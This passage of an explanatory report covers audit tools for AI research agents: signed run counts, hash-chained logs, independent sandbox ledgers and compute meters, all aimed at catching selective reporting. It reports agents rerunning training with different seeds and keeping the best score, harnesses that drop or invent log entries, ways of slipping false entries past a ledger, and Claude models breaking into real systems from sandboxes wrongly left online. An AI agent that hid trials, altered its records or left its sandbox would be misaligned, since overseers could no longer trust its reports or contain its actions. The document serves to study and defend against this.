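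The logs also show how the agents reached different conclusions. In the study of immigration and support for the welfare state, two agents with opposite beliefs obtained nearly the same negative estimate. The agent with an anti-immigration view accepted it as a finding, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. Agents with a pro-immigration view were also more likely to measure immigration by new arrivals than by the number of immigrants already living in a country, and using new arrivals tended to give more positive results. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes, the two groups still reached opposing conclusions, but the gap between them was smaller.

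A verified count could not distinguish an agent that explored evenly from one that concentrated on specifications where it hoped to find support, because agents in both groups ran a hundred specifications each. To tell them apart, whoever receives the results needs to know what each specification was and what result it produced.

The recipient of a result could also generate a range of possible analyses to compare it with. Miao and colleagues had agents with opposing and neutral beliefs generate several thousand specifications for the immigration question, at a cost of about $100, and kept those that passed review. They then compared 897 specifications reported by human research teams with this collection. Of these, 13.5% fell within its most extreme 5%, as did 40% of the statistically significant ones. This method requires the data but no log from the sender. It can't determine how many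 trials the sender ran, because an extreme result could come from a long search or from one unusual analysis.

If a log describes the whole search, a receiver can also calculate how likely that search was to produce its best result by chance. The tool whose PyPI page summarises Asher's study searches specifications and keeps a full ledger. In its demonstration, the tool tries 1,000 defensible specifications on data with no effect and finds one with a p-value of 0.001. It then repeats the same search on 200 other datasets with no effect, which puts the chance of finding a result at least that significant at 64%. This correction is straightforward because the search follows a fixed plan. For an agent that changes course after each result, the receiver would have to rerun the agent as well.

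An agent can also select results after it has finished its analyses. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), on Daniel Vaughan's blog, describes a study in which a prompt that invited confirmation raised the share of verdicts in favour of a hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The prompt changed which results the agent reported, but not its statistical analysis. Counting the trials would not reveal this selection, but comparing the logged results with the report could.

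### When the log contains every result

A log may also show that an agent has misled itself. In a long project, the agent decides whether each result is an improvement and builds on the apparent successes, so it relies on its own reading of the evidence. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 119 such runs on twelve tasks. A language model extracted what the agent had claimed and done, and a program checked that every quotation appeared in the record. Where the record contained each experiment's actual score, the researchers could compare it with the agent's verdict.

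One task was the nanoGPT speedrun, in which agents try to break a record for training a small language model quickly. When agents read a result as an improvement, the logged score beat the run's best so far only 16% of the time. They still built on 91% of these supposed improvements, and 194 of the 324 follow-up experiments (60%) rested on a gain that was not real. Noise mostly explains this, since repeating the same configuration changed the outcome by more than most deliberate changes did. An agent that tries many small changes will see some lucky scores even if none of the changes helps.

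The test for a real gain is strict because an experiment that improved on the starting point but not on the run's best counts as a failure. It may also be lenient, because with so much noise, some of the 16% of experiments that set a new best probably did so by chance too. Only repeated runs could separate these from lasting gains.

On a set of chip-design tasks, experiments that agents called improvements were no more likely to beat the previous best than those on which they gave no verdict (29% versus 31%). To find this, Shi and colleagues needed each experiment's score, the agent's interpretation of it and a link to what the agent tried next. They could not have found it from a final report or a count of runs alone.

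The same records also show a familiar kind of selective reporting. In one set of tasks, agents had ten hours to improve a small language model for a particular test. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 rarely broke the rules. Shi and colleagues found four instances, and in three of them the agent trained the same recipe with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training, and kept the version with the best score. That version would look the same as one from an honest single run, so detecting the selection requires a record of the other attempts.

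Reading the records of a single run this closely took a median of 652 calls to a language model, so the method suits occasional audits better than routine use. Some models' records also omitted their reasoning, and in those cases Shi and colleagues could not tell whether an agent had failed to draw a conclusion or had drawn it without writing it down.

### Who kept these logs

In all these studies, the researchers who examined the logs had controlled the experiment or obtained the records from those who did. Nobody in the studies stood to gain by hiding a run from them. Luo et al. required the systems to log every trial, while Miao et al. and Bertran et al. ran their own agents. Shi et al. used records from existing benchmarks, written by the harness, the program that passes messages between an AI model and its tools. They state that their checks rule out a forged timeline as long as the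 harness writes the record.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with every paper an AI system produces. The author would then supply any evidence of his own selective reporting. He could run the system ten times and submit only the best paper with its log, which would be genuine and complete for that run. The auditor could not learn about the other nine runs. The author could also delete unwelcome trials from a single log, and the auditor's ability to detect selection would probably fall back towards the 32% it achieved with the paper alone.

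Logs can be easy to edit. To create enough examples of projects that used test data in training, Luo and colleagues inserted this fault into existing projects and altered the logs to match. The auditor then gave correct answers for 80% of the projects in that group. This was a sensible way to test whether the auditor could recognise the fault, but a dishonest author could alter a log in the same way to hide one. Signed run counts and second logs kept outside the harness, which later sections examine, are meant to make such changes harder.

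Records can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. Shi and colleagues compared their method with the rulings of one benchmark's auditors, who had found eleven runs in which the agent cheated. The method flagged ten of them and missed the eleventh because the script that prepared the training data was never recorded.

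## K-Veritas: a signed record that states how many runs took place

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose that an independent service sign the record of each experiment so that its author cannot later alter or deny it. They call this property experiment nonrepudiation, after the computer security term for a party's inability to deny having sent a message. To show that the idea is practical, they built K-Veritas, a program that observes an experiment as it runs and produces a signed report. They posted the proposal in May 2026 and have since revised it. The current program also counts the runs.

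### What conferences check now

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks authors to confirm on a checklist that they have disclosed their training details, error bars and computing resources, but an author with invented results can tick every box. Some conferences also offer artifact evaluation, in which volunteers run the submitted code and award badges if it works. This shows that the code can produce results, but the paper's numbers may come from a different, luckier run. Many papers also lack working code. Keita and Homan cite a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four security conferences, in which 40% of the papers included artifacts and 44% of those artifacts ran.

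Logging platforms such as Weights & Biases and MLflow come closer to providing a count, because they can save the settings and scores of every run. But the author decides what to log and which runs to share. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) still proposes building on these platforms. Authors would submit the logs behind each claimed result, and reviewers would check that they match the paper. Most researchers already keep such logs, which rarely contain anything confidential, so the extra work would be small. This is an advantage because the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences it examined.

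Their scheme would detect a reported number that did not come from a run, unless the author also forged the log. Hicsonmez and colleagues list choosing the best of several training attempts as a bad practice, but their scheme would not reveal such a search because they ask for logs only of the experiments that support the paper's claims. The computer-vision conference CVPR introduced optional uploads of Weights & Biases logs in 2026, mainly to record how much computing each paper used.

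### From command to signed report

To use K-Veritas, a researcher types its command in front of the one that starts the experiment. The recording program, which Keita and Homan call the observer, hashes the code files when the run starts and again when it ends, so a change in between would show. During the run, it samples processor, memory and graphics chip (GPU) activity and captures what the experiment prints, including the scores.

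When the researcher seals the session, the observer puts all this into a record and computes a single SHA-256 hash of it. It sends the hash to the attestation service, which signs it with a key that the researcher never holds. The researcher receives a PDF report containing the record and the signature. Anyone can check the report on a web page, which recomputes the hashes and tests the signature against the service's public key.

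Keita and Homan require six properties of any such system. *Passivity* means the observer does not change the computation. Otherwise the signed numbers would come from a modified experiment. *Data blindness* means researchers do not have to share their data, so a hospital could use the system without exposing patient records. K-Veritas can include a hash of the dataset in the report. In Luo and colleagues' study, some agents replaced the supplied dataset with their own. A reader with a hash of the original dataset could have detected this by comparing it with the hash in the report.

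*Execution-binding* links the reported numbers to a particular run. The hash of the printed output provides part of this link, but a script could print an accuracy that nobody measured, so the report also compares the results with the hardware readings. If a paper reports hours of GPU training but the readings show an idle GPU, something is wrong. Keita and Homan describe their consistency score as one heuristic among many that later tools will refine.

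The other three properties concern the signature. *Tamper-evidence* means changing a score, a timestamp or even one printed character invalidates the signature. *Key separation* keeps the signing key away from the author, who could otherwise sign any record. *Independent verification* means a reader can check the report without trusting the author.

### Counting every invocation

A signature on one run does not show how many others came before it. A researcher could train a model with forty random seeds, look at the scores and have the service sign only the best run. Keita and Homan include this attack in their threat model, and K-Veritas counters it with run anchors. Each command the researcher starts through the observer is one invocation. When it ends, the observer registers it with the service, even if it crashed or the researcher interrupted it. The researcher can still leave runs out,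 but the report then gives both how many runs occurred and how many he kept.

The forty seeds would therefore appear as forty invocations, of which the researcher kept one. The reader could assume that the other thirty-nine scores were no better. As the first table above shows, a success picked from many trials is much weaker evidence than a success from a single trial. Without the anchors, the reader could not tell which kind the researcher had reported.

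However, one invocation can include many trials. If a command starts a script that fits a hundred specifications and prints only the best, the report would list one invocation. A reader with the code would see that the script loops over specifications, and the hash prevents the author from showing her a different script. But K-Veritas lets authors include only a file's hash instead of the file itself, so she may not get the code.

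The count can also be too high, because a run that crashes from a typo gives the author no result to select. Interrupted runs are harder to classify, since the researcher may have stopped them to free the machine or because she disliked the early scores. Registering every run makes sense, but readers need to know why each one ended before they use the total to correct a result.

She also needs to know what the total covers. One of Keita and Homan's example records, for a small neural network that trained in six seconds, lists three linked runs in its session. If the author had opened a new session after a disappointing start, the earlier runs might not appear in that total. K-Veritas keeps a public ledger of who signed what, which could help her find the author's other sessions, but she would need to be sure she had found them all to get a count for the whole project.

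Another weakness is that the observer registers a run only when it ends, by which time the researcher may have been watching the scores for hours. If the machine loses power shortly before the end, the service may have no record of the run. Registering the start as well would leave a trace of any run whose end was never registered.

### What the published records contain

A record from October 2026 covers a reproduction of llama2.c, a small open-source program for training and running language models. It lists one invocation, which the author kept, and a duration of 2 hours 23 minutes. Keita and Homan give more detail about another October record, which tests a published language model called Mamba-370M:

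| Line of the record | Entry | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Independent reproduction of public code | The person who ran it did not write Mamba |
| Duration | 5 minutes 15 seconds | A repeat would have been cheap |
| Results | 0.556 and 0.695 on two standard tests | These are the numbers a paper would have to match |
| Hardware activity | 3,136 samples, 374 seconds of processor time, GPU use up to 97% | The machine did substantial work |
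| Coherence check | Coherent (0.36) | The readings moved together, as they would in a single computation |
| Code files | 84 tracked, 4 of them withheld | The hashes cover all 84, but a reader can't inspect four |
| Invocations | 1 (1 kept, 0 failed) | The observer registered no other attempt |
| Hashes | Source code, printed output and data | A later change to any of them would show |
| Signature | RSA, 4,096 bits | The service signed this exact record |

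The invocation line is the line relevant to selective reporting, and it is believable in both records because someone reproducing another team's work has a known number to match and little reason to search for a lucky one. The durations also matter, because thirty-nine hidden attempts at the llama2.c run would have taken almost four days on the same machine, but the same number of attempts at the Mamba test would have taken less than three and a half hours.

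For a third record, from a research project called Sεbεn, they would have taken about 70 seconds. The run lasted 1.8 seconds, and the observer collected eight hardware samples, which showed no measurable use of the processor or GPU. According to the report, this is too little to judge whether the activity was coherent. Keita and Homan present this admission as a strength, since a good record should include its limits. But many statistical analyses are just as short, and for those the hardware readings provide no evidence that the script calculated its result instead of printing a chosen number.

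### What the mathematical guarantee covers

Keita and Homan express the security of their protocol as a bound on the chance of a successful forgery. Let R be the record of the run that the observer witnessed, R* the record that the author presents, and σ* the signature attached to it. For the attackers the protocol covers,

Pr[σ* is valid for R* and R* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash.

Here ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature, and ε_hash is the chance of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero for the methods K-Veritas uses, so once the service has signed a record with forty invocations, the author can't change the number to one.

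Suppose he runs thirty-nine attempts without K-Veritas and uses it only for the fortieth. The observer witnesses one run, and he submits its record unchanged. R* equals R, so he has forged nothing, and the bound holds for a report with a count of one. An author can run any number of unwitnessed attempts without violating the bound, because the formula limits only what he can do to the record of a witnessed run.

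The signed count is therefore a minimum. A count of forty is a good reason to discount the best result, but a count of one could still come from a search of any size. A later section works out how much such hidden runs should lower a reader's belief in the result.

The protocol does not cover every attacker. The service receives only hashes, so it cannot tell a false record from a true one. It relies on the observer to write a true record, and the observer runs on the author's own computer. Keita and Homan acknowledge that an author who controls the operating system or the hardware could feed the observer false readings. They suggest that important submissions may eventually need hardware attestation.

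### The version for agents

When an AI agent does the research, a single invocation may cover hours of work and hundreds of analyses. Keita and Homan therefore describe a second property, agent nonrepudiation, which applies to the agent's individual actions. Before the session starts, someone specifies in a "designation" which kinds of action the log must contain, such as running a script or starting another agent. The service then signs an opening entry that contains the designation, the session's identity and the start time.

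The log is a hash chain. Each entry e_j identifies the agent that acted and contains hashes of what it did. Its link is ℓ_j = Hash(e_j ‖ ℓ_{j−1}), where ‖ denotes concatenation. The service signs the last link when the session closes. The log also shows which agent created each sub-agent, so if an agent hands forty analyses to forty sub-agents, those analyses remain visible.

A chain can reveal that someone removed an entry, but not that an entry was never written. The agent version addresses this by having the recording software commit an entry before it allows the action to take effect. An agent therefore can't run an analysis, see a poor result and then leave the analysis out. Keita and Homan conclude that no designated action can happen without a log entry, a form of completeness by construction.

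This is stronger than anything the ordinary run count offers, but it applies only to the designated actions. If the designation covers running a script, and the agent writes one script that loops over a hundred specifications, the log will contain one entry for all of them. To count trials, a reader would have to examine the scripts, unless the designation required a separate action for each analysis. A chain also preserves false entries in the same way as true ones.

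The guarantee also assumes that the agent and its operator can't bypass or replace the recording software. In the published construction, the service signs the opening entry and the final link. If the service receives nothing in between, an operator who controls the machine could build a shorter chain from the same opening entry before asking for the final signature. Sending each link to the service as the software creates it would prevent this.

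An operator who abandons a session after a bad result has already asked the service to sign its start. If the service published a list of sessions that started but never closed, readers could ask about them. The list would still omit any agent that the operator ran without the recording software.

### Making fabrication more expensive

Keita and Homan admit that determined cheats will find ways around the system, but they argue that cheating will take more effort. At present, an author can fabricate a result with a text editor. With a signed record, the author has to run real computation or compromise the operating system, and someone who runs a heavy computation to produce chosen numbers is already doing most of the work of real research.

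The argument is convincing for a model that takes days to train. It is weaker for an analysis that takes two seconds, because a fake run of that length is no harder to produce than a real one. The argument also addresses fabrication more than selection. An author who tries forty specifications without the observer and then repeats the chosen one with it needs one extra run. Keita and Homan themselves say that recording the number of runs reduces selective reporting, but that nonrepudiation alone does not eliminate it.

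Selection is probably more common than fabrication. In a meta-analysis by Fanelli, about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, while up to 34% admitted to other questionable research practices. Still, preventing fabrication would make a count of trials more useful, because a limit on trials can tempt a sender to fake results, as in Felgenhauer's model of preregistration.

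Keita and Homan also concede some more practical limits. A signed experiment may still be badly designed. Anyone who breaks into the attestation service could sign false records, so the service needs careful management. Keita and Homan would eventually like several independent services. Authors who don't use the protocol produce no record, so it works only if conferences require or strongly encourage it.

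The K-Veritas paper proposes that conferences first make signed reports optional, then expect them, and finally require them, and it estimates that this would take three to eight years. For companies with confidential systems, it suggests a minimal report with final scores, timestamps, software versions and random seeds. This report omits the number of runs, so if companies chose it, readers would lose the one figure that bears on selective reporting.

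Keita and Homan built K-Veritas, and most of the published evidence that it works is their own description and examples. They do not report a test in which outsiders tried to deceive it. In their table comparing it with checklists, artifact evaluation and logging platforms, K-Veritas meets every criterion, with a note that universal use depends on conferences requiring it. The table has no criterion for whether the record includes all the runs.

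Adoption is at an early stage. In October 2026 the public registry held 43 records from nine areas of computer science, and Keita and Homan were still inviting conferences to try the optional phase. The number of records is weak evidence of outside use. The Mamba reproduction, for instance, ran on the same models of processor and graphics card as Keita and Homan's own demonstrations, so they may well have run it themselves. If they did, it is independent of Mamba's developers but not of K-Veritas's.

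### Ledgers that experimenters keep themselves

Most developers who report how many attempts their research agents made count those attempts themselves. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 such systems, finds that 67% state the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them. Only 38% release the random seeds or detailed traces that would help someone else reconstruct a run, so for many systems readers lack the material to check the reported number.

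Even a record that the agent keeps itself can improve an analysis. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an agent whose execution record includes every statistical test it attempts, even those that do not support its claims. The system uses this record to correct for multiple comparisons, so the agent can't get a milder correction by mentioning fewer tests. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent must save its plans in version control before running the experiments that use them, and its files also include a timeline and the cost of every language model call. A separate reviewer checks these records, but the research agent keeps them in its own directory.

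Companies also keep such records for their own use. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (Zhuang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company, where agents adapt published methods to the company's recommendation software. Each agent has a budget of machine experiments, and the system keeps failed runs for diagnosis but does not use them to support claims. In 26 of 30 adaptations, a later round beat the first, and in 22 the last round was worse than an earlier one. Someone who saw only the best round could not tell how uneven the search had been. Because the company relies on the results of its own experiments, it has less reason to deceive the reader than an author seeking publication.

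*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes the most thorough ledger of this kind. A language model proposed changes to machine-learning programs, and a separate control program checked whether each change was allowed, ran it and evaluated the result. Before each trial, the control program wrote a file marking it as pending. When the trial ended, the program added one entry to the ledger, whatever the outcome, and deleted the file. If the system crashed, the leftover file blocked further trials until someone recorded the interrupted one as a failure. Like the agent version of K-Veritas, this system creates a record of each trial before anyone knows the result.

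Wong ran 1,445 trials on six tasks and released a ledger entry for each. The control program kept 236 changes and discarded 662 that ran properly but brought no improvement. The other 547 trials failed, for example because the program crashed or the proposed change was impossible. The 898 trials that were kept or discarded are therefore the starting point for counting how many scores Wong's agents could choose from.

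To show what a weaker log would lose, Wong also ran 50 trials with a loop that recorded only successful ones. The log omitted 43 of them. In one campaign all 30 trials failed, so the log was empty, as it would have been if nobody had run anything. Wong points out that the loop was designed to omit failures, so the figure does not estimate what a typical log loses. The missing trials also had no valid scores, so they differ from the unfavourable results that a selective author leaves out. But a reader who found gaps in such a log could not tell whether they came from crashes or disappointing scores.

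The language model could not decide what went into Wong's ledger, which protects against an agent that hides its failures. But Wong was in charge of the control program and chose which ledgers to count. The total of 1,445 leaves out development runs, quick software tests, and some earlier experiments on giving the agent a memory. Wong discloses these exclusions, and there are ordinary reasons for them. Readers can recompute every figure for the 1,445 trials from the released files, but they have to rely on Wong's account for anything outside those trials.

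## A second log kept by the sandbox: the Hearsay experiments

Readers of Wong's ledger have to trust the program that wrote it. The same is true of most records of agent runs, because the harness that drives the agent also writes the log. If somebody later disputes what the agent did, an outside auditor has only that log to go on. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what such an auditor can check. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's statement about its own conduct does not prove it. The agents in the study repaired software instead of analysing data, but a harness that can omit a message can also omit an unfavourable trial.

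### A sealed record can be false

Dai and colleagues audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen don't keep an append-only log. The other three do, and one of them protects its log with a checksum, but the same software computes the checksum.

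A language model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line that supported each one. A model from another developer judged all sixteen again and also found none that qualified. Human annotators mainly checked the audit's verdicts on other properties, so this finding depends largely on the two models' judgements. The audit excludes products whose source code is not public, such as Claude Code.

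A hash chain or a signature would be the easiest protection for a framework to add. To test this, the team added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, an open-source coding assistant, and then made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph in which the model supposedly reported that it had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

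A chain protects an entry only after the harness has written it. If a harness never logs thirty-nine of forty trials, the one entry it writes still forms a valid chain. An outside signature like the one K-Veritas uses has the same weakness.

### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could still tell that something was wrong with a record. They had five harnesses work through fourteen tasks, twice each, and made altered copies of 115 of the records, each with one entry removed, changed or added. Three language models and a panel of people judged both the originals and the copies, but no panelist saw both versions of the same record.

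| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro caught the most alterations, but it also flagged about two in five of the originals as altered. If one record in ten were altered, fewer than one in five of the records it flagged would be altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged few originals but missed half of the alterations. These rates apply to careful alterations, because the team had revised its method of altering records until Claude Sonnet 5 could not reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both side by side.

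Omissions matter most for selective reporting, and a missing reply was very hard to notice. When the team asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 5 of 13 honest records and 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. DeepSeek V4 Pro doubted the honest ones more often. Claude Sonnet 5 doubted all 14 records with the invented paragraph, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that paragraph every time as the agent's own report.

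The models were much better at using a record than at checking it. They identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, and in 17% or less when they had only the final code. But they labelled too many of their quotations as corroborated, meaning supported by something other than the agent's own words. The share they labelled this way was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. The auditor that Luo and colleagues used to examine AI-written papers also had to assume that its logs were accurate.

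### Two records of the same run

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose a second record from a source the harness does not control. Every harness has to call a model and act on the computer, for example by running a script, so the team put a logging program at both points. One part sits between the harness and the model and copies every request and reply. The other logs every process, or running program, that starts in the sandbox and every file that changes. These entries make up the sandbox ledger, which is itself a hash chain with timestamps from a public service.

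Another program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. The harness has omitted any message that appears only in the ledger, and has invented or rewritten any message that appears only in the record. In the aider test, this comparison found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented paragraphs.

The comparison matches text, so it does not depend on anyone becoming suspicious. It does need 15 to 26 lines of rules for each harness's file format, and some exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds, such as an error message shown to the model. The logging program delays each model call by only about a millisecond. The ledger has to hold only slightly more data than the records it checks, although the team's version stored nearly three times as much.

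An auditor would usually have one unfamiliar record and no original to compare it with. The main tests recreate that situation, using agents that ran on different models from the one used to develop the rules.

| Runs | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
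| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the top row makes the comparison look more accurate than it is, because the team wrote some of the exemptions after seeing these records. With only the exemptions the team had named beforehand, the comparison would have flagged 37 of the 115 originals. The middle row is the best evidence that the method works, because the team fixed every rule and exemption before the first GPT-5.5 run. In the bottom row, five of the 52 detections depend on a later correction to how the scoring program read one harness's files.

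A program can also avoid false alarms by being too lenient. The team checked for this by comparing 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the same rules flagged all 199.

### Attempts to get past the ledger

Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add a false entry that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same run succeeded, because the comparison checks only whether a message occurred, not how often. A harness could therefore repeat an earlier report of success after a later failure, undetected. A stricter version, in which each ledger entry can match only one entry in the record, caught all 50 attempts in a second round. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, while the original version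 flagged none of them.

A false result is harder to detect when the harness also shows it to the model. In 14 runs, the team tried to change a failing test's output to a pass before the model saw it, so the false result also entered the ledger's copy of the model traffic. The process log still showed the failure in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, because a program returns a number called an exit code when it ends, and a failed test returns a different code from a successful one.

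This protection would be much weaker for research results. A script ends normally, with the same exit code, whether the p-value it calculates is disappointing or impressive. If a harness changed 0.40 to 0.04 before passing the output to the model, the exit code would not reveal the change. An auditor would have to rerun the script or keep a copy of its output recorded outside the harness.

### A fault that nobody planted

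The ledger also revealed a real fault in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness. If a model includes more than one tool call in a reply, or uses an unsupported option, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for another. The model receives the rejection, but the saved record omits both the rejected reply and the rejection.

Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released. With GPT-5.5, 19 of its 28 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, and 37 of 412 calls were missing overall, yet each record looked complete. Across all the harnesses, 33 unaltered records out of 365 would have misled a reader, and 31 of them came from SWE-agent.

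SWE-agent refused at least 35 of the 37 missing calls, so these never ran and were not hidden trials. A count of the commands that did run might still have been right. But a harness can lose entries without anyone intending to deceive, and its record gives no sign of the loss, so an auditor who counts the entries cannot tell whether they cover everything the agent tried.

### Counting trials from a ledger

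The study measured how well a ledger exposes altered records and did not test whether it gives a correct number of trials, so its use for counting is an inference from the design. Suppose an agent runs forty analyses with forty separate commands and the harness records only the best one. The ledger would contain all forty commands, the replies in which the model requested them and the processes they started, so a reader could count the trials without the harness's record.

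She would need to count the entries in the ledger itself instead of relying on the comparison. If the agent ran the same command forty times and got the same output each time, one entry in the harness's record would match all forty in the ledger, and the comparison would report nothing missing. The comparison also skips commands shorter than twenty characters, such as "python train.py". The process log would still show every start.

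The number of processes can differ from the number of trials. Agents start processes to list files, install software and run tests, so somebody has to decide which processes produced a result that the agent could have reported. A single process can also fit a hundred specifications in a loop, which is also a problem for K-Veritas's count of invocations. The ledger helps somewhat with loops, because the script usually passes through the model traffic when the agent writes it. A reader could find the loop and see how many specifications it covers, even if the script prints only the best result.

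The ledger counts only what passes through it, so the sandbox must have no other way out. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues closed every network route except the one through the logging program, and no outside connection succeeded. In an earlier repeat of the aider test, a similar barrier had unintentionally stopped aider from downloading a list of model settings, and several runs ended early.

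A misconfigured sandbox can leave an agent connected to the internet. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that this had happened in four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during simulations that were supposed to be offline. An agent with such access could run analyses on another machine. The local ledger might record the command that started them but would not record how many were run.

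### Who keeps the ledger

Dai and colleagues treat the harness as untrusted and assume that the sandbox operator is honest. That suits a company checking the software it uses. The assumption is less safe when a researcher runs the sandbox, keeps the ledger and wants to publish the result, since he could rewrite both records so that they agree.

The model provider may store its own copy of each call, which an auditor can use to check the ledger independently. The team retrieved copies of all 708 calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs in the middle row of the table above, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. The team looked up each call by its identifier, which can confirm calls in the ledger but would not reveal any that the operator had removed. To find those, an auditor would need the provider's full list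 of calls for the account. Even that list would omit any analysis the researcher ran by hand, because it would cover only calls to the model.

Trusted timestamps and outside anchoring make a record harder to rewrite later. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that seals the record of an agent run with a signature, a timestamp from an outside authority and an entry in an append-only log. Independent witnesses can sign the state of that log, so its operator cannot show different histories to different auditors. But whoever holds the signing key can still sign a false record, and the guarantee doesn't cover runs that never reach the log.

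NovaFabric also discards entries when its storage buffer is full, rather than hold up the agent. That is sensible for a system that must not interrupt a business, but counting trials requires a complete log. K-Veritas's version for agents makes each action wait until it has a log entry.

An early build of NovaFabric recorded no network calls, file changes or human approvals in any run and reported no error. Seyedkazemi Ardebili discovered this by comparing the records with a list of the kinds of events each run should have produced. The seal could not have revealed the gap because it protects only what the recorder captures.

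*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes publishing a digest of the log on a public blockchain at regular intervals. It estimates that one digest per hundred events would cost about $2.30 for 100,000 events. If the agent produces one event a second, an operator has at most about 100 seconds to remove a failure before the next digest makes later changes detectable. The published digests also expose an operator who keeps two versions of the log, each with a valid hash chain, and shows them to different people.

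Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, the chain continues from the previous entry to the next without a gap. They suggest that special hardware could eventually prove that the computer was running an unmodified recorder, which would make the recorder harder to bypass.

Neither system supplies a second writer like the one in the Hearsay experiments. NovaFabric can capture traffic through a program between the agent and the model, which is also how half of the sandbox ledger is recorded, but it does not compare this traffic with a separate record from the harness. Both systems could protect a sandbox ledger from later changes, if the ledger was true when they sealed it.

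*Notarized Agents* (2026) uses log writers outside the operator's control. Each service that an agent calls signs its own receipt and publishes it, encrypted, in a public log. If an agent bought forty training runs from a participating cloud company, the company's receipts could show all forty requests. However, reading the receipts requires the key of the agent's owner, so a reader would need the owner's cooperation. An analysis run on the owner's own computer would produce no receipt.

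## Metered compute: a ceiling on the number of trials and the correction it allows

K-Veritas and the sandbox ledger list events, so a trial that bypasses them leaves no gap in the record. A compute meter shows only a total, but every trial on a metered machine adds to it. If the meter covers every machine the sender could have used, the receiver can work out how many trials there was room for. When total use is C and no trial can cost less than c_min, the sender ran at most

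C/c_min trials.

Suppose the meter shows 100 accelerator-hours, where an accelerator-hour is one AI chip used for one hour. If each trial takes at least half an accelerator-hour, the ceiling is 200 trials. If a trial can take as little as 0.01 accelerator-hours, or 36 seconds on one chip, the ceiling is 10,000.

A signed run count gives the receiver a minimum number of trials and a meter gives her a maximum, so together they can leave a narrow range. If the sender discloses runs that account for 96 of the 100 metered hours, at most eight more half-hour trials fit into the other four. The receiver then knows the total to within eight, provided each disclosed run was a single trial.

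### What the receiver does with a ceiling

In the worst case, the recipient can assume that the sender ran as many trials as the ceiling allows and reported the best. If none of the trials found anything and their scores vary only by chance, following a normal distribution, the best of ten scores lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 200 about 2.7, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Raising the ceiling fiftyfold, from 200 to 10,000, raises that margin by only 40%.

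A result that merely beats this average is weak evidence, because a search through pure noise beats it about 45% of the time. A receiver who wants to be fooled at most 5% of the time can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of trials. The last column below shows how much more data a sender needs, compared with a single trial, to give a real effect an 80% chance of passing.

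| Most trials possible | Average best result from pure noise (standard deviations) | Bonferroni threshold for the p-value | The same threshold in standard deviations | Data needed, relative to one trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.005 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 0.00025 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.000005 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The p-value threshold is divided by the number of trials, but the equivalent threshold in standard deviations rises slowly, because normal noise produces so few extreme values. Raising the ceiling from 200 trials to 10,000 means the sender needs about 50% more data. The burden is larger for an honest sender who ran one trial and cannot prove it, since even the ceiling of 200 triples the data he needs.

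A loose ceiling on the number of trials adds little to the correction only if the scores have thin tails, meaning that extreme scores are very rare. Averages over many observations, such as accuracy on a large test set, usually come close to meeting this condition. With heavier tails, a loose ceiling makes the correction much larger. If the chance of an extreme score is inversely proportional to the cube of its size, the best of 10,000 scores lies nearly four times as far out as the best of 200.

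### Choosing the minimum cost

The ceiling is only as good as c_min, which has to be the cost of the cheapest trial the sender could have used, whatever a typical trial costs. Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give training times for several programs that classify the sentiment of sentences. The times differ by a factor of more than 4,000, and so do the ceilings they imply for 100 hours on one machine:

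| Program | Time to train once | Most trials in 100 hours | Average best result from pure noise (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.56 seconds | 230,769 | 4.6 |
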